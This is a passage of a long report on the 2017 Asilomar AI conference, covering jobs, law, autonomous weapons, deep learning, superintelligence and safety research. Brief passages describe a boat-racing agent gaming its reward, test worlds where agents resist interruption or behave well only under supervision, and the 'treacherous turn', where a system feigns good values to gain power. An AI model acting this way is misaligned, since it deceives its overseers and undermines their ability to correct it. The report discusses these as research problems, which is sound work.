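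His central chart came from the MIT economist David Autor, who ranked American jobs by their 1979 pay and then tracked how each pay group's share of employment changed.

| Period | Where the share of jobs fell | Where it grew |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1989 | Low-paid jobs | Middle-paid and well-paid jobs |
| 1989–1999 | Further up, towards the middle | The lowest-paid jobs and some good ones |
| From 1999 | Little change over most of the range | Fairly low-paid jobs, mostly services in person |
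| Most recent years | The middle | Well-paid jobs |

These figures are shares, so they do not show whether the total number of jobs was falling, and McAfee stressed that it was not. American unemployment was below 5%, and employers had added jobs every month for more than six years. He thought the problem was the quality of the new jobs, such as home care work at $8 to $10 an hour with no fixed schedule or health insurance. Median family income had hardly grown since about 2000.

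McAfee used manufacturing figures to argue against a rival explanation, trade with China. American factories produced about as much as those of Germany, India, France and Italy combined, and their output had grown for decades, although employment in them had peaked in 1979. Autor and a colleague had compared several possible causes and found that the replacement of routine work explained the changes best. Middle-paid jobs had also shrunk as a share of employment between 1993 and 2010 in every European country that McAfee showed.

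This is a good argument that technology was a major cause, but trade may also have contributed. Total output can rise while particular industries move abroad, and European countries imported Chinese goods as well.

McAfee was more careful about what had caused the social damage. About 12% of American men of prime working age neither had a job nor wanted one, and among those with no more than a high-school education the figure was close to 20%. Deaton and Anne Case had found that death rates were rising among the least educated white Americans, mainly from suicide, drugs and alcohol, and liver disease. McAfee found this terrifying, but repeated that he was showing correlations and did not claim that computers had caused the deaths. His charts showed that Europe had also lost middle-paid jobs, but without the same rise in deaths, so something particular to the United States must have contributed.

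The remedies he proposed at Asilomar were education reform, less regulation and a larger Earned Income Tax Credit, an American benefit that tops up the earnings of low-paid workers. In March he added faster economic growth and a safety net that depended less on having a traditional job, since many Americans got their health insurance and pensions through an employer.

Retraining was popular at the conference. Alexander was amused at how enthusiastic the top economists were about teaching unemployed truck drivers to code, though he also found a report of a programme that had turned Kentucky coal miners into web developers. A few successful graduates do not show that the same course would work for most drivers, or that there would be enough jobs for them. Siegel raised the further problem that people who have retrained once may soon have to do it again, and that some give up.

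### How fast

Cade Metz reported in Wired in February 2017 that AI researchers approached McAfee in the hallways after his talk and warned him that AI would eliminate far more jobs, and much sooner, than he expected.

McAfee based his timetable on "peak labour", the point after which an economy can grow while people work fewer hours in total. He looked at hours worked in the United States, which were still rising with output, while the researchers could see what their systems were learning to do. McAfee thought he would live to see the peak, but not within a decade.

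Neither kind of evidence is conclusive. Hours worked can keep rising until shortly before a technology becomes good enough, so they give little warning. But a machine that can do a task in a laboratory does not immediately replace workers, because a company has to buy it, fit it into the work and find that it costs less than a person. Siegel expected the cheapest human labour to be automated last because of this cost comparison. McAfee himself acknowledged that machines were moving beyond routine work, the kind Autor's figures covered. If they did, the pattern of the previous 40 years would be a poor basis for forecasting the next ten.

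More recent figures support part of the researchers' warning. *Preventing Jobless Growth*, Digital Watch's summary of a panel discussion, reports that employment fell 13–16% among workers aged 22 to 26 in occupations exposed to AI, while productivity rose 14–35% in some sectors. This is evidence of harm to people starting their careers, but not yet of mass unemployment.

### Who should get the money

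McAfee shared his panel with Jeffrey Sachs, Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Sachs took a longer view of work than McAfee and began with the improvements. About 70% of Americans did manual work in 1900, compared with about 10% in 2017. On an average day, 42% of adults worked, for 7 hours 34 minutes each, or about 3 hours 10 minutes when averaged over all adults. Sachs estimated that this average had probably fallen by more than half, which he considered a major improvement in people's lives.

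The gains had not reached everyone. Sachs divided national income among raw labour, physical capital and human capital (the skills people acquire through education). Raw labour's share had fallen from about 50% to about 30%. He argued that as AI improves, people who own capital will grow richer and leave it to their children, while workers without much education will earn less and have little to leave, so the children of the poor and the working class will lose the most.

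Sachs therefore wanted to tax the owners of capital and spend the money on the young, through free tuition for skill training and tax credits for low-paid workers. But he also presented a possible scenario for 2050 in which human capital loses income as well. In that case free tuition would be a poor investment, because it would train people in skills that no longer paid. The tax would still raise money, but the government would have to give it to people more directly.

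A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, is the best-known way of doing that. Brynjolfsson put it first among his 17 policies. Siegel said that technology entrepreneurs on the West Coast favoured it, and that he was surprised at how little the loss of work worried them. He noted that the people who recommended a life of leisure had very rewarding jobs themselves. He also asked who would set the size of the payment, after thousands of years of societies distributing wealth mainly through work.

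McAfee based his objection on experiments in Seattle and Denver that gave some families a guaranteed income in the 1960s and 1970s. By his account, which he admitted was oversimplified, those families worked fewer hours and more of their marriages broke up. However, the experiments were an imperfect test because they used a negative income tax, under which a family loses part of the payment as it earns more. That alone gives people a reason to work less. A basic income that everyone keeps would not have this effect, though it would cost much more.

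The choice between a basic income and McAfee's tax credit depends largely on the disagreement about speed. A tax credit raises the pay of people who have jobs and encourages others to find one, so it suits an economy with plenty of badly paid work. People with no earnings do not receive it. If the researchers in the hallway were right, many people would be in that group, and the credit would fail them when they most needed help. McAfee did not have a full answer. He said in March that a good safety net combined with meaningful work would be ideal, but he still worried about what would happen if people had the safety net without the work.

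The government was paying little attention to AI. MIT IDE's *Redefining Work, Income in the AI Economy* (2017) reports that Sachs called AI developments "huge" at an MIT seminar on 24 March, the same day that Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin said AI was not even on his radar.

The afternoon finished with Daniel Kahneman's conversation about happiness, which suited a session whose official question was about purpose as well as income. Kahneman's research had separated how people feel from moment to moment from how satisfied they say they are with their lives. Different measures of well-being can give conflicting results. McAfee cited research on young American men who were out of work and played video games for many hours a week, and who said they were very satisfied. Yet among less educated white Americans generally, deaths from suicide and overdoses were rising. Judging a basic income by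 what its recipients said about their lives could therefore lead to a different conclusion from judging it by how long they lived.

### Scherer on risks that nobody can avoid alone

Sunday's session covered what governments and courts could do. Its official question was how to make "legal systems, international treaties and algorithms" fairer and more efficient and help them keep pace with AI. Scherer, a lawyer in private practice, spoke first.

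Scherer (2017), in *Public Risk Management for A.I*, defined a public risk as a potential source of harm that is mass-produced or widely distributed and that the people in danger cannot control. Nuclear power stations and cars with faulty brakes are examples. Such risks hardly existed before industrialisation. Scherer (2018), in a later version of the talk titled *Public Risk Management for AI*, explained that at that time legislatures met infrequently, specialised agencies did not exist, and people dealt with most risks by settling individual disputes. Factories and railways overwhelmed that system, so societies developed the methods below.

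| | Formal methods | Informal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm happens | Legislation, agency rules, subsidies | Industry standards |
| After harm happens | Common law | Consumer choice |

Scherer doubted that any of these alone would work well for AI. Regulators can inspect a nuclear plant because it is large and stays in one place, but a small team can develop risky software without anyone noticing. A danger may also arise only when components from different makers interact, and those makers may be in different countries. Even a regulator with access to the whole system may not understand why it behaves as it does. Another obstacle is that the law assigns rights and duties to persons, and machines are not persons.

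Consumers know less about the risks than producers do, so the market is no substitute. Insurance is difficult too, because insurers have little experience from which to calculate premiums and a very large accident could ruin them. Scherer compared self-regulation to a fox guarding the henhouse. Industries that regulate themselves usually end up with weak standards or strong ones that nobody enforces, since a company that dislikes the rules can leave or never join.

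He nevertheless saw reasons for hope in AI. Companies had started before a disaster forced them to, and outsiders such as lawyers and ethicists were helping to write the rules. He named two private initiatives, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies had founded in 2016.

He proposed letting the courts enforce standards that the industry wrote. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, people have a duty of care to avoid harming others, and judges decide what reasonable care requires. For example, makers of delivery robots might agree in writing that a robot must stop when a sensor fails. One company never joins the agreement and leaves out the feature, and its robot injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian sues, and the court asks what a careful manufacturer would have done. If the court adopts the written standard, the company has to pay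 even though it never joined the agreement.

This is an elegant solution to the problem of enforcement and needs no new law. But it works only after someone has been hurt, so it is of little use against a disaster too large to compensate. The victim also has to identify the responsible company and show what went wrong, which is hard for the same reasons Scherer gave for doubting regulators. And a weak standard could protect the industry, since a company that met it would have a good argument that it had been careful.

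Scherer had earlier proposed a larger role for the state. In a 2016 article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, he suggested an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Makers of certified systems would have only limited liability. Unlike the method he described at Asilomar, this scheme would give companies a reason to submit to inspection before an accident. It would also require the US Congress to create the agency.

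Much therefore depended on who wrote the standards and how precise they were. Scherer's main example was the IEEE, an international association of engineers, which had published a draft called *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016 and was collecting comments. It planned a transparency standard that would reflect the different things users, accident investigators and lawyers need to know. Scherer noted the objections that companies would fear competitors copying their work and that openness might show criminals how the systems were built.

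He ended by telling the audience that they could not stop at general statements of principle, and his own argument shows why. A court can check whether a robot stops when its sensor fails, but cannot easily decide a case on whether a system was beneficial. He also welcomed the "rare opportunity" to shape policy without asking a government for approval. Critics such as Jack Stilgoe, who wanted the public to share in these decisions, would see that as a fault.

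### Roff on how much autonomy weapons already have

Heather Roff, the other Sunday speaker, worked on autonomous weapons at Oxford and Arizona State University. Roff had spent the previous year trying to develop a usable definition of "meaningful human control" with Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group. An FLI grant supported the work.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control. The second is that pressing a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, is not really control.

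The second premise matters more, because without it a military could satisfy any rule by putting a person in front of a screen. But it is harder to apply, because an inspector can check that a weapon has a button but not whether the officer who pressed it understood what was happening. Diplomats had deliberately left the phrase vague to keep countries talking, and a precise definition could have driven some of them away.

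Article 36's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control* summarises another of Roff's papers, which grounds the idea in the existing laws of war. Those laws require commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. The paper argues that if humans have to make these judgements, a commander may not use a weapon in a way that makes those judgements impossible. The argument has the advantage that countries have already accepted the underlying rules. An opponent would have to deny that humans must make the judgements and argue that the law governs only the result.

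Roff also collected data on existing weapons. Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, described a dataset of 256 deployed systems from the five largest arms exporters: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. For each weapon they coded 15 features, nearly all of them as simply present or absent, and combined most of these into three indices with a maximum score of 1:

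- self-mobility, such as navigating and homing in on a target;
- self-direction, such as identifying and ranking targets;
- self-determination, such as deciding to attack, changing its own goals or learning.

A missile that flies, navigates and homes but cannot loiter has three of the four mobility features. With equal weights, it would score 0.75 on mobility, but it could still score zero on self-determination. Many people would call such a missile automated, but few would call it a killer robot. The indices show this difference, and researchers can use them to track whether new weapons are gaining the features that worry people most.

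Roff and Moyes presented the scores as a way to show trends and relative differences, and they are reasonable for that purpose. They do not establish where to draw the line. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and a crude ability to recognise targets counts the same as an excellent one. The data also came from public sources, so secret capabilities are missing.

### The Sunday panels

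Roff then joined six others on the policy and governance panel, including Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, which wanted a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), published a month earlier, defined these as weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control over individual attacks. The proposed ban therefore relied on "meaningful human control", the phrase Roff was trying to define. Campaigners have reason to seek a ban before settling the definition, because negotiations over definitions can last until the weapons exist, but a country asked to sign will want to know which of its missiles it would have to give up. The talks were moving slowly, and Patrick Lin told Conn that the United Nations had made formal meetings on the subject official only in December 2016.

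Jason Matheny, the head of an American intelligence research agency, sat on the same panel. His presence and that of Irakli Beridze from the United Nations widened the discussion to races between countries. Alexander recalled participants saying that if two teams are equally close to a very powerful system and the first to finish wins a great deal, both have reason to skip the safety tests. Regulation can prevent this within one country, but between countries only cooperation can. A ban on weapons faces the same difficulty, since each side would need to trust that the other was obeying it.

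The panel on AI and law brought together Calo, Scherer, Kate Crawford, Sam Altman and Kent Walker, Google's chief lawyer. Scherer's optimism depended on the goodwill of companies like Altman's and Walker's, which would also bear the burden of the transparency he discussed. Crawford studied people harmed by biased automated decisions that nobody can examine. Requiring companies to disclose a system's workings only to regulators may be too weak a standard for those people, but requiring public disclosure may force companies to give away their most valuable property.

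Lin, who was in the audience, described another legal puzzle in his interview with Conn. A driver who swerves by reflex and hits someone has had an accident, and few people would blame the driver. If a self-driving car makes the same movement, somebody programmed or trained it beforehand, so the injury can look premeditated. Courts have long treated accidental and premeditated harm very differently. Applying that distinction strictly would punish a manufacturer for planning for emergencies, even if its cars killed fewer people than human drivers did.

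The last panel, on ethics, consisted of Kay Firth-Butterfield, Wendell Wallach, Francesca Rossi, Huw Price and Margaret Boden. Rossi's research aimed to build ethical limits into machines. Wallach and the lawyer Gary Marchant had proposed governance coordinating committees, which would track what governments, companies and other bodies were doing about a technology and look for gaps. Firth-Butterfield was involved in the IEEE's effort to write standards for designers.

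Both Rossi's approach and the IEEE's require somebody to choose the ethics. Lin pointed out that the Asilomar principles already reflected such a choice. Their goal of benefiting as many people as possible assumes consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. Taken alone, that view could justify severely harming a few people for the sake of many, which rights are supposed to prevent. Lin signed the principles anyway. He told Conn that "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if norms were the main line of defence, but he thought they were much better than nothing.

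## The sessions on human-level AI, superintelligence and technical safety

Friday's opening session had three talks on AI research, between Brynjolfsson's talk on the economy and Calo's on law. Yoshua Bengio described what current methods could and could not do, Viktoriya Krakovna reported on the grant workshop, and Stuart Russell argued that AI researchers had set themselves the wrong goal.

### Bengio on what deep learning lacked

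Bengio was a pioneer of deep learning, the training of neural networks that have many layers. He began his talk, *Creating Human-Level AI* (Bengio, 2017), with deep learning's successes in speech, vision, translation and games. Several of these used attention, a mechanism he had helped to invent. It gives each part of a network's input a weight, so that the network relies more on some parts than others. Google had recently used attention in Google Translate, and human judges rated the new translations far above the old ones. Five months after the conference, Google researchers published the transformer, a network built almost entirely from attention, and today's chatbots are based on it.

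Bengio also explained why deep learning works even though the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. Suppose photographs of people differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the person wears glasses or is a child. That makes over a million combinations, too many for a program that needs an example of each. But a deep network can learn the features separately. If each feature takes 100 examples, all 20 take at most 2,000, and the network can then handle combinations that were not in its examples. This reduction depends on the world being made of parts that combine in this way, which Bengio presented as an assumption.

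He nevertheless judged the field to be "still far away" from human-level AI. All the industrial successes had come from supervised learning, in which people label the examples, and the networks often relied on superficial clues. A network might detect an animal from the greenery behind it and so miss a cow on a beach. The missing abilities he listed included learning without labels, finding the causes behind what a system observes, planning over long periods, and having enough common sense to understand language. He also wanted systems that could reason about dangerous situations they had rarely seen, so that a car would not have to drive off a cliff to learn that this is dangerous.

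Towards the end, Bengio pointed out that an AI could understand the world without having much influence on it. But he expected people to want AI that acts, and such AI would have to learn human values, because people disagree too much about ethics to write them down. According to his next slide, on new research into finding the separate factors that make up the world, a system can discover those factors only by acting, which would mean that an AI that only watches understands less.

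Bengio has since returned to the passive option. Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026 he presented "scientist AI", which would make honest predictions without favouring any outcome. He hoped it could guard against other systems that deceive people or develop their own goals.

### Russell on machines with the wrong purpose

Krakovna spoke next. For guests who had missed the workshop, she posed a question for each research area, such as how a system can recognise that it is somewhere unfamiliar, and briefly explained how each grant winner hoped to answer it. She finished by encouraging everyone to talk to the grant winners.

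In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) assumed that AI will eventually make better decisions than people, because it will use more information and look further ahead. Civilisation is a product of intelligence, so more intelligence could bring enormous benefits. But Russell quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want. King Midas chose the wrong purpose when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Russell thought the weakness went well beyond AI, because economics, statistics and control theory also assume that somebody outside the theory has supplied the right objective.

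His remedy was the robot from the workshop, which is unsure what people value and learns it from their behaviour. On Friday he added a standard for success. He said researchers should define a formal problem, assume a machine that solves it arbitrarily well, and prove that people are better off with the machine than without it. They should then move the theory gradually closer to reality.

A proof of this kind would hold however capable the machine became, whereas a test covers only the situations the testers thought of. But the proof would apply to the people modelled in the formal problem, who are much more consistent than real people. Russell recognised this, calling humans "nasty, irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed" and giving that as a reason for working hard.

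Scott Alexander suggested on Slate Star Codex that the difficulty goes deeper, because people may not have anything as orderly as a utility function. A machine that assumes they do might predict their behaviour very well but acquire values that nobody would call moral. He had the impression that the technical people at the conference thought a machine could be uncertain about its reward, but that this would require fundamentally rethinking reinforcement learning.

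Russell expected commercial pressure to help, because even a modest household robot needs some grasp of human values. He illustrated this with an invented headline about a deranged robot that cooks the family's kitten for dinner. He suggested that researchers start with personal assistants and smart homes, and use simulations in which disasters hurt nobody. Ultimately he wanted safety to become part of what AI means, just as civil engineers say they design bridges without adding that the bridges stay up.

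Russell held the same view about the order of work in a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* He compared making a finished AI system safe to making safe whatever arrives on an alien spaceship. He called that approach hopeless and wanted the field to become more like aviation or nuclear power, with systems that are safe by construction.

### What human-level AI still needed

Demis Hassabis, Ray Kurzweil and Yann LeCun spoke on Saturday morning. Hassabis's company, DeepMind, had made AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016. According to Alexander, the program had improved greatly since then, and its makers were trying to work out what perfect play looks like. It was winning with moves that human masters had dismissed centuries earlier, and one master said he would have slapped a student for trying such a strategy. The champion Ke Jie concluded that "not a single human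 has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

Hassabis did not think that success at Go was close to general intelligence. In an article in the journal *Neuron* that July, he and three colleagues described abilities that the brain has and AI still lacked: grasping the physical world intuitively, learning from a few examples, applying old knowledge to new tasks, and planning by imagination. Kurzweil relied more on trends. He had long predicted that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, mainly because the computing power available for a given price grows exponentially. Bengio's list also included more computing power, but as only one of several items, since a faster computer still needs a program that can learn the right things.

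In *A Path to AI*, LeCun (2017) thought the central obstacle was machines' lack of common sense. His example was the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large". Grammar alone does not settle what "it" refers to, but anyone who knows how objects fit into containers knows that "it" is the trophy, and that changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. LeCun defined common sense as the ability to fill in blanks, such as a missing word, the hidden side of an object or what happens next. He thought machines would have to acquire it as children do, mostly by watching the world.

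He compared learning to a cake and sorted the ingredients by how much information each gives a machine.

| Type of learning | What the machine predicts | Information per trial | Part of the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised, or predictive | Any missing part of what it observes, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits, though unreliable ones | The sponge |
| Supervised | A category or a few numbers supplied by people | 10 to 10,000 bits | The icing |
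| Reinforcement | An occasional reward | A few bits | The cherry |

LeCun supported this with an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds. Setting all the connections by learning would therefore take about 100,000 pieces of information per second. The senses supply information at that rate, but rewards and lessons from other people supply far less.

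The main difficulty was uncertainty. If a program has to predict a video of a pencil balanced on its point, the pencil may fall left or right, and the program makes the smallest average error by predicting a blur of the two. LeCun wanted it to pick one plausible future and show it sharply. He thought the most promising method was the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces predictions and a second tries to tell them from real footage, so the second can learn to reject blurred predictions. His team had used this method to predict a few frames of video, but he admitted that it was "far from a complete solution".

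For safety, LeCun proposed a two-part objective. One part would be a fixed safeguard, which he compared to instinct. The other would learn its human trainers' values by trying to distinguish their actions from the machine's. He joked that for once he agreed with Russell, but they agreed only on the second part. People would have to write the fixed safeguard in advance, and Russell had argued that they leave things out when they do that. A machine that copies its trainers will also learn their mistakes, as Owain Evans had found at the workshop.

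LeCun described the objective as measuring the agent's "happiness" (his quotation marks). Alexander recalled that a few people at the conference brought up the ethical treatment of reinforcement learners, though he was not sure anyone was serious. One expert answered that the problem was trivial, because programmers could raise every reward by the same amount, turning +10 and −10 into +30 and +10, without changing what the machine does. This is true of a task that never ends, because every course of action gains the same total. In a task that can end, the extra reward gives the machine an incentive to keep going. Even if the machine's behaviour stays the same, that does not settle whether a machine that gets +10 feels any better than one that gets −10.

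The three speakers' panel on the remaining obstacles also included Bengio, Anca Dragan of Berkeley, Guru Banavar of IBM, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, Tom Gruber of Apple and Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI Lab, but not Kurzweil. Bengio and LeCun had both named learning without labels as the main obstacle in their talks. Schmidhuber had worked since the early 1990s on a related idea, artificial curiosity, which rewards a machine for finding things it can learn to predict better. Dragan studied how robots can work around people who react to what the robots do, a different obstacle that even a perfect model of falling blocks would not solve.

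Bengio and LeCun were right about learning without labels, although the breakthrough came from text and LeCun had emphasised video. Large language models get most of their knowledge by predicting the next word, and training by reward then makes them more useful. LeCun (2025) still argued that machines need to learn from the senses. He acknowledged that AI could pass the bar exam and prove theorems, but said that he still had no domestic robot, even though any ten-year-old can clear a table without practice. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the two million fibres in the optic nerves carries a byte per second, the child has seen as much data as all the text used to train a large language model.

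The leading laboratories no longer expect human-level AI to be far away. Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Hassabis gave a 50% chance of human-level abilities by the end of the decade, and Dario Amodei expected systems at the level of Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. In a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis said in June that people would look back on this period as "the foothills of the singularity".

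### Bostrom on openness and the race

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, opened the afternoon session on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released neither slides nor a video of his talk. Legg had taken the subject seriously for years, and in 2011 he had estimated a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028.

In *Interactions Between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom (2017) answered the session's first question, what would follow human-level AI, with "Superintelligence". He illustrated the answer with Lee Sedol's comments on playing AlphaGo. In October 2015 Lee expected to win by a near landslide, in February 2016 he was confident of winning at least this time, and after the third game in March he felt powerless. AlphaGo had passed the human level as it improved. Go is a favourable case, however, because a program can play itself millions of times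 and every game has a clear winner, while much of what people do can't be scored this way.

Most of the talk was about whether AI developers should share their work, a delicate subject because several people from OpenAI were in the audience. Bostrom observed that sharing narrows the gap between the leading developer and the next one. He suggested that the gap might be a couple of years if developers kept secrets and a few months if they were very open, and would be zero if they shared everything. A small gap makes it harder for one group to keep all the benefits.

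He then described three conditions under which a small gap would be disastrous. The first is that making an AI safe takes a lot of extra work after the AI is finished. If that work takes six months, a developer with a two-year lead can do it and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead has to skip it or fall behind. The second is that a safe system initially performs worse than an unsafe one, so a careful developer loses to a careless one.

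The third condition is what Bostrom called the vulnerable world hypothesis. At some level of technology, attack may become so much easier than defence that any small, competent group could destroy the world. The risk then depends heavily on how many groups have access. If each has a 1% chance of using the technology in a given year, the chance of getting through the year safely is about 97% with three groups and about 1 in 23,000 with a thousand.

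Bostrom recommended openness "for now", during which the leading groups should prepare to cooperate more closely. He wanted them to coordinate or pool their research, develop the ability to withhold discoveries until it was safe to share them, and commit credibly to sharing the benefits. That commitment is essential because outsiders would have no reason to trust a closed group that might keep all the benefits.

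The argument shows that a lead is useful, but not that the leader will use it for safety. A developer also has to know how large its lead is, and secrecy hides that from everyone. Bostrom did not say who would decide which groups were trusted. The guests were poorly placed to settle that question, since by Alexander's account they were mostly Americans and Europeans with weaker contacts among Chinese researchers.

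Hassabis shared this worry. A slide by Dafoe, who was also at Asilomar, quotes him from January 2017 on avoiding a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening and safety gets cut". He thought such a race would be especially hard to prevent between national governments. The foundations that Bostrom hoped for were still missing in September 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they could not slow down safely on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that week, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

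Jaan Tallinn gave the afternoon's third talk and then joined the nine-person superintelligence panel, which came between the talks and the technical panel. The panelists discussed what would probably happen if people succeeded in building human-level AI, and what they would like to happen. The other members were Elon Musk, Russell, Bostrom, Kurzweil, Hassabis, Bart Selman, David Chalmers and Sam Harris. Sam Harris' *Superintelligence* (2017) names Max Tegmark as the moderator. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) describes how the panelists passed a microphone along the line to answer whether superintelligence was possible. Each said yes until it reached Musk, who said no, and the audience laughed because everyone knew he thought the opposite. Musk later proposed connecting human brains directly to machines as the best way to live with superintelligence,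 a few months before he unveiled Neuralink, a company that would attempt it.

### The technical panel

The last panel on Saturday discussed what researchers could do now to improve the chances of a good outcome. Its members were Amodei of OpenAI, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Legg, Richard Mallah of FLI, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Krakovna. All six already worked on making AI safe or reliable, but their research priorities were very different.

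A slide published by MIRI arranges three research agendas by when the work might matter. Amodei's agenda, at about five years, deals with foreseeable faults in systems such as self-driving cars and personal assistants. The agenda by Jessica Taylor and colleagues at MIRI, at about ten years, concerns highly intelligent systems built with current machine learning. The agenda by Soares and Benja Fallenstein, at about 15 years, seeks new theory. The slide's author described these times as personal judgements.

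Amodei wanted problems that researchers could reproduce in a working program. OpenAI had trained a program to collect as many points as possible in a boat-racing game. Metz recounted that it scored points by spinning in circles, hitting walls and ramming other boats. Researchers can change the reward or the training and see at once whether the boat behaves better.

Soares thought that researchers did not yet understand, even in principle, what a highly capable system would be doing when it reasoned well. One gap is that ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical statement a probability of 0 or 1, because the statement is already either true or false. But a machine that has not calculated the billionth digit of π should presumably give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. In September 2016 Soares and four colleagues had published an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities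 to unproved mathematical statements, though far too slowly for practical use. Another gap is that standard theory places the decision-maker outside the world it is deciding about, while a real computer is part of that world and can alter itself.

The choice between them depends on what advanced AI will look like. If it develops from existing machine learning, Amodei's experiments will transfer at least in part, and researchers can test whether a remedy works. If it works in some new way, a fix for the boat may be useless, while a general theory of reasoning might still apply. But Soares's theory describes ideal reasoners, and a powerful system may be nothing like them. A theorist can also work for years without any experiment to reveal a mistake.

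Legg's work was close to Amodei's, and both helped to develop the algorithm for learning from human preferences that OpenAI and DeepMind published in June 2017. Krakovna and Legg then helped to write a set of small test worlds, published that November, in which an AI agent could show faults such as resisting interruption, damaging its surroundings or behaving well only under supervision. Theorists like Soares had identified some of these problems, but the tests were experiments of the kind Amodei wanted.

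Ermon had an FLI grant to make the probability calculations inside AI systems more reliable. Russell's robot needs reliable probabilities to determine when to defer to people. Mallah had led FLI's survey of the field, which put nearly every approach on one map. Such a map helps people notice neglected areas, but it does not rank projects for funding.

Bostrom had shown his own unranked list of 11 technical agendas an hour or so earlier. It included corrigibility (building a system that lets people correct it), agents that seek people's approval for each action instead of pursuing a goal, and interpretability (finding out what is going on inside a system). Alexander explained that interpretability mattered because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which a system may appear to follow human values during training because it has worked out that good behaviour will earn it more power.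 Watching the system from outside cannot rule this out. Alexander also noted that DeepMind employed a Go master to explain AlphaGo's decisions to its programmers.

### Etzioni's objection

Etzioni, who had been on the morning panel, told Metz, who was writing for Wired, that discussions of superintelligence were "a distraction from what's real". He quoted a poet's advice to have fewer imaginary problems and more real ones, and counted jobs among the real problems. He also said he had never met an AI researcher who didn't care about the consequences.

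Etzioni and Russell had already argued about this in print. In 2016 Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main evidence about when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers' opinions, and he responded with a survey of his own. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell wrote with Allan Dafoe in MIT Technology Review, replied that Etzioni had missed the point, because Bostrom's book was influential for its explanation of the danger, not for a forecast.

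Russell's Friday talk at Asilomar contained the best answer to the objection, though it did not mention Etzioni. Russell responded to a list of reasons for ignoring the risk. To those who thought it was too soon to worry, he asked when people should start to worry about an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2066. Some researchers compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. Russell said the situation was more like spending billions on moving humanity to Mars with no plan for what to breathe. To those who thought human-level AI would never happen, he recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day.

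The Rutherford story shows only that an eminent expert can be wrong, and plenty of experts who said "never" have been right. In a more recent example from AI, Metz reported that two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, LeCun had called such a machine unlikely. The asteroid comparison is stronger, but it assumes that something is definitely on its way, which Etzioni doubted.

Russell's most useful reply was that the distant problem and the present one overlap. He asked whether all mistakes in labelling photographs are equally bad. A program that treats them as equal gives labelling a person as an animal the same weight as confusing two breeds of dog. Such a program has the wrong objective, as King Midas did, and this fault was already hurting people in 2017. Work on it is not a distraction, even if superintelligence never arrives. The reply does not apply to everything on Saturday's programme,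 since Bostrom's advice on sharing research is much less useful without very powerful AI. But FLI's grants were small, so the research took little money from other problems, though it may have drawn press attention away from them.

Etzioni argued his case more strongly at an event in Palm Springs in March 2018, where, according to Metz, he said that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists the call to start worrying was "very much a fringe argument". That description did not fit Russell, Selman, Legg and Amodei, who were all on stage at Asilomar and were AI scientists who took the risk seriously. Hassabis, another of these scientists, thought Musk was too extreme, as was Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who had called Musk's warnings irresponsible. Hassabis told Metz that the danger had not arrived yet and that researchers should use the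 time to prepare.

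## What was kept and what was changed from the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting

The main conference at Asilomar followed much the same plan as the January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. Both meetings opened with an evening reception and closed with lunch three days later. Both had five three-hour plenary sessions, left the early afternoons for small groups, and held a banquet on the second full day. The table compares the 2015 programme published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with the 2017 programme published by Conn.

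| | Puerto Rico, 2–5 January 2015 | Asilomar, 5–8 January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group photograph | 79 | 141 |
| Names on all published lists | 84 | 158 |
| Scientific committee | 11 members | 7 members, all from the 2015 committee |
| Funding and support | Jaan Tallinn, FLI, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Tallinn, Elon Musk, Alexander Tamas, Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, Open Philanthropy |
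| Before the main meeting | Nothing | Two-day grant workshop |
| Plenary time | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Talks | 17 | At least 15 |
| Panels | 4 | 8 |
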